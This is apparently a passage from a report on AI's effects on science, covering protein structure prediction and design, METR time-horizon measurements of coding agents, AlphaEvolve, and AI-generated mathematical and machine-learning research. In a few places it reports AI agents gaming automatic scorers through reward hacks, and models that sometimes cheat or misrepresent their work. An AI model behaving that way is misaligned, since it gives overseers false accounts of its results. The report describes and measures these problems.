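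Much of biology is poorly suited to this kind of automation. For example, to find out whether a protein helps cause a disease, researchers need different experiments in each case. They have no archive of 130,000 solved cases and no agreed way to score an answer, and it can take years to learn that an answer was wrong.

### Complexes and new proteins

Since 2020 developers have worked on questions that AlphaFold 2 left open, starting with complexes, in which several molecules fit together. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with other proteins, DNA and drug-like molecules. The research institute Biohub (2026) built ESMFold2 on a language model it had trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and published the model's predictions as an open atlas. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes the atlas as going far beyond AlphaFold's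 database.

The latest CASP, the 17th, ended in Rome in late 2026. Xinhua reporters 毛 and 杨 (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in overall accuracy on single proteins and in the combined ranking for complexes. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best of the resulting structures. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) also leaves the predictor unchanged. For each complex, its agent changes how the related sequences are fed into a fixed model, guided by the model's confidence scores. Average accuracy and the quality of the top-ranked structure rose, but the best structure in each batch improved less. Today's predictors often seem to produce a better structure than the one they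 rank first. couteiral calls the progress since AlphaFold 2 marginal. That is hard to dispute for single proteins, where scores near 90 left little room for improvement, but complexes still have much more.

Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. The designer starts with a job, usually attaching to a particular target, and needs a new protein to do it. A common method uses a chain of specialised models. RFdiffusion, from Baker's group, proposes a shape, a second model chooses a sequence that should fold into it, and a structure predictor checks the result before anyone makes the protein. In the original RFdiffusion paper, 19% of the designs attached to their targets in the laboratory.

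General models now do some of this work. In August 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported working designs for 14 of 15 targets, with 22% to 35% of the individual designs binding. Claude produced these designs by running specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* went further in November, with the model working out the shapes itself by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each of five targets. Specialised models still chose the sequences and screened the candidates. In a second experiment, GPT-6 rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions bound.

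These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the teams used different targets and screened their candidates differently. Both systems faced the same tasks on MotifBench, a computer-scored design test. OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The released GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

### Measured effects on research

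AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein structure that used to cost $100,000 to determine, but it hasn't so far put experimenters out of work. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024, and found no slowdown after AlphaFold's release. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. One reason experiments continue is that AlphaFold 2 typically predicts a protein's default shape, while biologists often want to see the shape it takes with a drug attached. Another possible reason is that experienced crystallographers prefer to keep doing crystallography.

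Crystallographers did change how they work. They can interpret their X-ray data much more easily if they have a similar structure to start from. For proteins with no known relative, the share of projects using this method rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half, because a prediction could now serve as the starting structure.

Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold has drawn experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins according to how much of each one AlphaFold 2 predicted with high confidence. For a fully covered protein, deposits rose by 41% and follow-up work on already solved proteins by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise. These are comparisons between proteins, so they can be true even though the total hardly changed. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*,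 find nearly the opposite. The share of structures from novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and the fall stopped after AlphaFold's release, mostly among proteins with confident predictions. They estimate a gain of 4.4 points by late 2024, assuming that the decline would otherwise have continued at the same rate. Mohnen and Gans assume that, after adjusting for earlier differences, research on well-predicted and badly predicted proteins would have followed the same trend without AlphaFold. Either assumption could be wrong, so the question remains open.

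The evidence on biology outside structure determination is better. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, about which AlphaFold revealed little, with proteins that had none, about which it revealed a great deal. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and left out papers that only reported structures. Research on previously unsolved proteins grew by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and the gap reached 35% to 40% by 2024. Some of that growth may be work that shifted from solved to unsolved proteins, since the method measures only the difference between the two groups.

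In one of their examples, the biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of an obscure sperm protein, which led her team to suspect that it forms a complex with two other proteins and that this complex attaches to the egg protein. The team then tested this experimentally and published the results in 2024.

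Hill and Stein repeated the comparison for an early stage of drug development, in which chemists test whether small molecules attach to a protein. They detected no shift towards the newly predicted proteins, but the estimate is imprecise and companies don't publish much of this work.

In a study supported by Google DeepMind, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with similar researchers who didn't. The adopters submitted 45% to 49% more protein structures. Laboratories linked to AlphaFold published 5.1% more papers, and patents cited AlphaFold-linked papers 36.8% more often than other structural biology papers. But only 100 patents cited a paper that directly built on AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights the finding that such research is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. The study found this effect for individual papers but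 found no significant effect for researchers or laboratories.

AlphaFold's effect was probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Scientists who adopt a new tool early tend to be ambitious and well funded, and matching them to non-adopters by publication history removes only part of the difference. That may be why adopters deposited so many more structures while the field as a whole deposited about the same number as before.

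### A bottleneck removed or a single step automated

This history shows how quickly AI can make progress on a scientific bottleneck. After decades of slow progress by other groups, DeepMind went from its first CASP entry to predictions for nearly every known protein in under four years. Scientists also adopted AlphaFold 2 quickly. Sun and colleagues found that by 2024, 20.5% of new experimental structures came with papers that cited it.

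The increase of 16% to 40% in research on unsolved proteins is a large effect for a single tool. It is also a more realistic measure of the benefit than Google DeepMind's claim that the database has saved hundreds of millions of research years. That figure is roughly 200 million structures multiplied by a year or more of laboratory work each. But experimenters had solved 130,000 proteins in five decades and would never have attempted 200 million, so nobody would have spent most of those years.

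A more sceptical reading is that AlphaFold automated one step and left the slow ones in place. The lack of drug work on newly predicted proteins supports this. Hill and Stein reject the explanation that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins that matter for medicine, because as many as 4,500 proteins may be suitable drug targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that drug developers are waiting for evidence that a newly predicted protein plays a part in some disease. That evidence comes from experiments on cells and animals, which a predicted shape doesn't replace, and clinical trials come later still. Research linking these proteins to disease has grown since 2023, so the drug work may yet follow, but the evidence up to 2024 favours the sceptical reading.

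They are also right that AlphaFold 2 is weak evidence of general research ability, because people chose the problem, gathered the data and defined success. In the chain of five claims, it supports the claim that AI can speed up part of science, but not the claim that AI can do research.

It is less clear how far this applies to the general models of 2026. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on proteins from the 2024 CASP and barred them from using other neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when the database contained a similar structure, but averaged less than half its score when a search found none. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models predict structures by recalling proteins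 from their training data.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, at least for Claude. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested how well models guess the next amino acid in little-studied proteins. Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein language model tested, and recent Claude models also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public after the models' training ended. Anthropic seems to have built something like a specialised protein model into a general one by adding the right data. That is impressive, but it repeats AlphaFold's approach and wouldn't work for a problem without the data.

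General models may matter more as users of specialised tools. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work with Demis Hassabis, has described the open problem as getting machines that can read science and reason about it a little to work with systems that predict structures at a superhuman level (quoted in 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026)). Claude's binder designs are an early example. In September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that Claude had also spent just under four weeks rewriting more than 30 open biology models to run about four times faster on average.

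How much scientific judgment Claude contributed to the binder designs is a separate question. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) recommends reading the prompt that Anthropic published with the results. It is about 30,000 tokens long and explains which tools to use and when, how to filter the designs, and which scores to trust.

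## Code generation and software agents

AI researchers do nearly all of their work in code. They write programs that clean the training text, define the network, run the training and score the result, and a new idea usually ends up as a change to one of these programs. An AI that writes good software can therefore work directly on the process that produces AI, whereas better protein models help biologists but don't help anyone build the next AI system.

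Code is also unusually easy to check. Automatic tests grade a model's attempts in reinforcement learning and let the model find its own mistakes while it works. Other parts of AI research lack this advantage, since researchers have no test for whether an experiment was worth running.

### How coding agents work

The first widely used code models only completed text. OpenAI's Codex (2021) suggested the next lines as a programmer typed, or wrote a short function from a brief description. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) attempted harder problems from programming contests. It generated up to a million candidate programs, ran them on the problem's example cases and submitted at most ten of those that passed. It performed about as well as the average contestant. Neither model received the results of running its code. Developers later gave models access to files and a command line and trained them to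 use both, so that a model could use an error message to correct its code and try again.

A coding agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, an ordinary program that carries out the model's commands and adds the output to the text the model reads next. Suppose a user reports that an application crashes when a file name contains an accent. The agent searches the code for the function that opens files, then reads that function and the others it relies on. It writes a short plan with a guess about the cause and a way to confirm it. Next it edits the code, and often adds a test that reproduces the crash. It runs the tests, and if any fail, it reads the error messages, revises its guess and edits again. It repeats this until the tests pass or it runs out of time or tokens.

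Long jobs depend on the repair step. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake would finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. Anthropic describes a case in which most of the work was finding the fault. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days.

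### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring models by how long people need for the tasks the models can do. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. This scale is more intuitive than a benchmark score of, say, 70%, which doesn't show how much work an agent could take over.

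METR first determines how long the tasks take people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a few seconds to more than a day of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that skilled contractors with about five years of experience attempt most of them, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

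The agent then tries every task six times. METR's staff check suspicious runs for *reward hacks*, in which the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. Finally they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(–b × log₂(h/t)))

- p is the predicted chance of success.
- t is the time the task takes people.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.
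- b sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, so h is 137 minutes. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so b × log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which makes b about 0.56. The curve then predicts success on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate.

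The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task near the horizon can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a thousand-hour task, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count, because a thousand people could share them out.

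### From minutes to days

These are METR's estimates for leading models, some as reported by Anthropic, tdo and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 to about 90 minutes in different estimates |
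| o3 | April 2025 | 92 to 110 minutes in different estimates |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1.8 to 20 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than tripling each year. They suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, with a much steeper trend for recent models. Anthropic puts the recent pace at a doubling every four months, or eightfold a year, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at a doubling about every 3.5 months. The rise from Claude 3 Opus to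 Claude Opus 4.6 works out at about three months per doubling, or 3.6 if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval.

The forum post attributes much of the change to reinforcement learning, which developers were then scaling up from a small base, and predicts a return to roughly the old pace once further scaling gets expensive. This would fit Epoch AI's finding of a single jump to a faster constant rate. Readers of the post also pointed out that the 80% horizons, by contrast, rose quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope. METR considers the two trends very similar, so the difference may be noise in the latest 50% figures. But if the difference is real, agents were reaching harder tasks faster than they were becoming reliable.

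By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were no longer a reliable measure of the strongest models' time horizons. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, because few of its current tasks are that long and strong models solve most of the ones that are. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. In January she had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, but by early March she considered this much too low.

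Evaluations of the newest models therefore give descriptions instead of numbers. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR (2026) then judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its results on an exercise in quickly training a small language model on a limited budget.

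In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a revised measurement. It includes far longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Capability on tasks with automatic checks is still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff found none of them useful.

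### Objections to the measurement

The time horizon has attracted more criticism than most benchmarks, partly because investors and forecasters rely on it so heavily. Much of the criticism concerns the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which all the progress of 2025 took place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. There were just six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles, a subject on which Anthropic may have been reluctant to train. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can raise a model's horizon considerably. The topics were also public and matched what companies were training for anyway. One of the original paper's authors replied that he considered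 the small number and narrow range of tasks among the main reasons people overrate the measure.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and considers the results meaningless. He objects most strongly to the human timings. The original suite drew 97 of its 170 tasks from the HCAST collection, and METR based their lengths on 286 successful human attempts, about three per task. METR recruited the participants largely through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most couldn't expect to win. When METR compared such contractors with engineers working on their own codebase, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks METR used have public solutions, which models may have memorised.

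METR accepts part of this criticism. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and agrees that someone who knew the project would be faster. It also argues that the trend would hold even if every timing were wrong by a factor of ten. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because expertise may shorten a long task far more than a short one. In that case, the true growth would be slower than the graph shows.

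*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested much of this dispute by carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final estimates. The horizons were fragile. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It remains possible that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. The rate of growth on these tasks is therefore fairly reliable, but a claim such as "this model has a five-hour horizon" deserves little trust.

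The statistical model has caused smaller problems. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) reports that a mistake in regularisation, which keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes, had inflated recent horizon estimates, and that correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that the logistic curve may produce the exponential trend almost automatically. In reply, a METR employee fitted a different curve and another reader used no fixed curve at all. Both still found exponential growth.

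A subtler and stronger version of this objection is that the exponential trend depends on measuring difficulty in human time, which is valid only to the extent that human time tracks difficulty for AI. One reader noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66%, 70% and 75% on the underlying tasks, which looks like modest progress but is a tripling on METR's scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined the link between human time and AI difficulty using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easier range between early 2024 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration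 in that year probably reflects the choice of scale. The gains since then came in a range where difficulty does rise steadily with human time.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledged. A program scores them, the environment doesn't change while the agent works, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Witkin points out that on the messier half of the original tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. That result is from early 2025 and is a poor guide to how well current models perform, but the gap between clean and messy tasks remains. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks part of it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon also grew exponentially in other areas, such as self-driving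 and computer use, but from very different starting points.

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, shows the same gap within software. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. But when METR asked maintainers of such projects whether they would accept the agents' changes, it found that they would reject about half of those that had passed all the tests, according to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*. Tests check only what the people who wrote them thought to check, so a change can fix the reported bug and pass, yet still break something else, ignore the project's conventions, or leave code that the next programmer can't follow.

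This makes SWE-bench a poor guide to usefulness, though it doesn't show that agents are incapable of acceptable work. METR says agents could do better with more careful prompting or with feedback from people, which human contributors normally get. The agents in the study are also old now. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they were judging their own company's product.

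More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how the company's agents perform on its researchers' own tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two to three hours, far below the 16 hours that Claude Mythos Preview had reached on METR's suite months earlier.

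*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with what METR's trend implies for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizon is 33 times longer than the one at OpenAI, which Naam puts at about 12 minutes, and 41 times longer than the one at Google. The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, because Naam derived the implied horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index instead of from METR's tests. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, as he discusses. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute to these problems alone. With horizons of 12 minutes at 80% and two or three hours at 50%, success also falls much more gradually as tasks get longer than it does for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. On real work, agents fail at many short jobs, presumably because something other than length makes those jobs hard.

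Anthropic's figures are more favourable. Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes over time. Outside the AI companies, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Agents can save a great deal of labour without meeting that standard, and trials that measure productivity directly are a better test of whether they do.

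### Program search with an automatic scorer

When an automatic score captures everything that matters, passing the test is nearly the same as doing the job. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve (2025) for such cases. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and scores it. In each round, AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt, along with their scores. A Gemini model proposes changes, and the evaluator runs the resulting candidates. AlphaEvolve adds the promising ones to its database so later rounds can build on them. It also keeps some variety in the database, because a mediocre program with an unusual design may lead to a better one than the current best program would.

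AlphaEvolve can succeed even when its language model is wrong most of the time, because the evaluator easily discards bad ideas and the database keeps good ones. AlphaCode also generated many programs and discarded most of them, but it started each attempt from scratch, while AlphaEvolve builds on its earlier successes. The method depends on an accurate evaluator, since the search will exploit a scoring mistake as readily as it will find a real improvement.

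Ordinary agents can now run a similar search on their own. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. A 52-fold gain is possible only because the starting code is so slow, and engineers have long since removed such large inefficiencies from the programs that train leading models.

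AlphaEvolve worked on one of those programs, a *kernel* (a small, heavily used routine that runs directly on the chip) that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini. It searched for better rules for dividing large multiplications into blocks that suit the hardware, and candidates were scored by their measured running time. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rules had, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A model thus made training its successors slightly cheaper. The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of this kernel could have saved more than that.

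## AI systems that carry out research

Engineers choose the programs that AlphaEvolve improves and write the score it uses to evaluate them. Researchers must also find a question worth asking, and often nobody can say beforehand what a good answer would look like. By late 2026, AI systems did some steps of a research project very well and others hardly at all.

| Step | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
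| Choosing a question | People nearly always do this, though models choose smaller questions within a project. |
| Forming a hypothesis | Models propose and pursue their own ideas, and some of these surprise specialists. |
| Designing and running tests | Models do this alone when the test is a program. In laboratories, people still do most of the physical work. |
| Interpreting results | Models are improving, but they can overlook an important result in their own work. |
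| Checking | Computers check formal proofs and measured scores. Experts have to check the rest. |
| Writing | Models write whole papers, which specialists can find very hard to read. |

### Navier–Stokes blow-up

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where a model needs no laboratory and a computer can check the result. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for proofs. A person or model writes out every step in Lean, and a small program checks whether each one follows from the axioms. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

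The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved in September that blow-up can happen. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the terms in the equations become enormous but still cancel exactly enough to keep the outside force smooth.

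About 10,000 agents worked on this at the same time and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it. The agents produced around 130 billion tokens on this problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

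People contributed a good deal. The general strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their construction used an outside force that was not smooth, so the prize problem remained open. The agents found the missing step. OpenAI's staff did roughly what the head of a large laboratory does, but in four days. They chose the problem after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, then assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When a group of nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without friction (the Euler equations), the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to pass useful ideas between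 groups.

The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced related results 12 hours earlier, and Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI benefited from work the two did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but can't rule out that de-identified usage data helped improve its models.

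In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked this result and two others by how well people had digested them. A proof of blow-up for the Euler equations came first because it already had a readable write-up. The Navier–Stokes proof came second, with a clear strategy but no proper paper yet. A proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which among other things governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, came last. An internal AI model produced it under Alpöge's direction, and it exists only as an enormous Lean file, so mathematicians have to extract the reasoning from the code.

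### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach as the matrices become very large. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is at most about 2.81, and by 2024 that bound had fallen to about 2.371. ω can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

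*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two proofs that together put the exponent at 9/4, or 2.25, rather than 2. In early October, OpenAI released a proof that a method with this exponent exists, and on 24 November it released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. The second proof works by contradiction. Some networks of simple components can test whether all the items in a list are different, and a separate argument shows that such networks can't be smaller than a certain size. If a faster way to multiply matrices existed, one could use it to compress these networks repeatedly until they fell below that size.

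Human mathematicians have worked through the first half. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, three other researchers extended the result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and Shpilka (2026) wrote up the method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Trust in the second half rests mainly on Lean. The formal version covers the exponent but leaves out algorithms that use division, although the paper's main theorem includes them. On 30 November Maier knew of no outsider who had rerun the check. Five days later, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported rebuilding the whole Lean proof and passing it through two separate checking programs.

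*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model also settled a question from the 1970s in an intermediate step, which two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed. The step is the first proof that a Boolean circuit (a network of elementary logic operations) for a problem of this kind must grow faster than its input, and such bounds are relevant to the P versus NP question. Zamir concluded that people are still needed to decide which ideas matter, at least for now. But OpenAI's staff also missed the result, which was in a long, badly written paper that arrived among hundreds of others, so the oversight reflects the volume of output as much as the model's judgment.

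### Hundreds of results at a time

Navier–Stokes took an exceptional effort, so the release that OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* is a better guide to what the models do routinely. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that the release contained papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A typical result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

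At release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon repaired 14 papers and withdrew three others that a sign error had undermined. None of those three had a Lean proof. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much mathematical guidance the other prompts contained.

The work varies a lot in originality. One paper proved a major partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and, by its own description, did so by making two existing methods compatible. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, was much more original. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the model had built a completely new kind of code, which she called "some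 alien craziness", and that the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

Mathematicians value hard problems partly because trying to solve them produces ideas for the next ones, so a proof that nobody understands is less useful to them than an ordinary proof. In early September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The quick human proofs of the 9/4 bound show that people can recover ideas from such proofs, at least when several specialists try. But with hundreds of papers arriving at once, many will have to wait for specialists to study them, unless models also explain and apply the results.

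### Automated projects in machine learning

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which an automated pipeline came up with machine learning research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review. The review was for a workshop at a leading conference, where the standard is lower than for the conference itself. The result shows that a system could carry out all the steps and reach a passable level, but it provides little evidence about whether the paper was worth writing.

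A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 is more informative because it had a score and a human comparison. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which will matter if people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The floor was the score of the weak supervisor on its own. The ceiling was the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. Any method falls somewhere between them, and its result is the share of the gap that it closes:

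share recovered = (score – floor) / (ceiling – floor)

Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with each other, and recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached about 65% and the agents just over 79%.

The comparison was uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people might work 80 or 100 in a week. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a laboratory could easily afford the extra hours. People also did a large part of the research by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules.

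The more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were trying to raise a score in a small experimental set-up, and such a search can find methods that depend on peculiarities of the set-up. Human researchers have the same problem, but they usually test fewer ideas against the same score. This limitation matters a great deal for AI research because nearly every idea is first tested in a small model and is useful only if it works in a large one.

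AI systems have improved more at running and repeating experiments than at any other part of research. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Finding out why an experiment went wrong is harder for them. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Models also sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, so somebody has to check a reported success before building on it.

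### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

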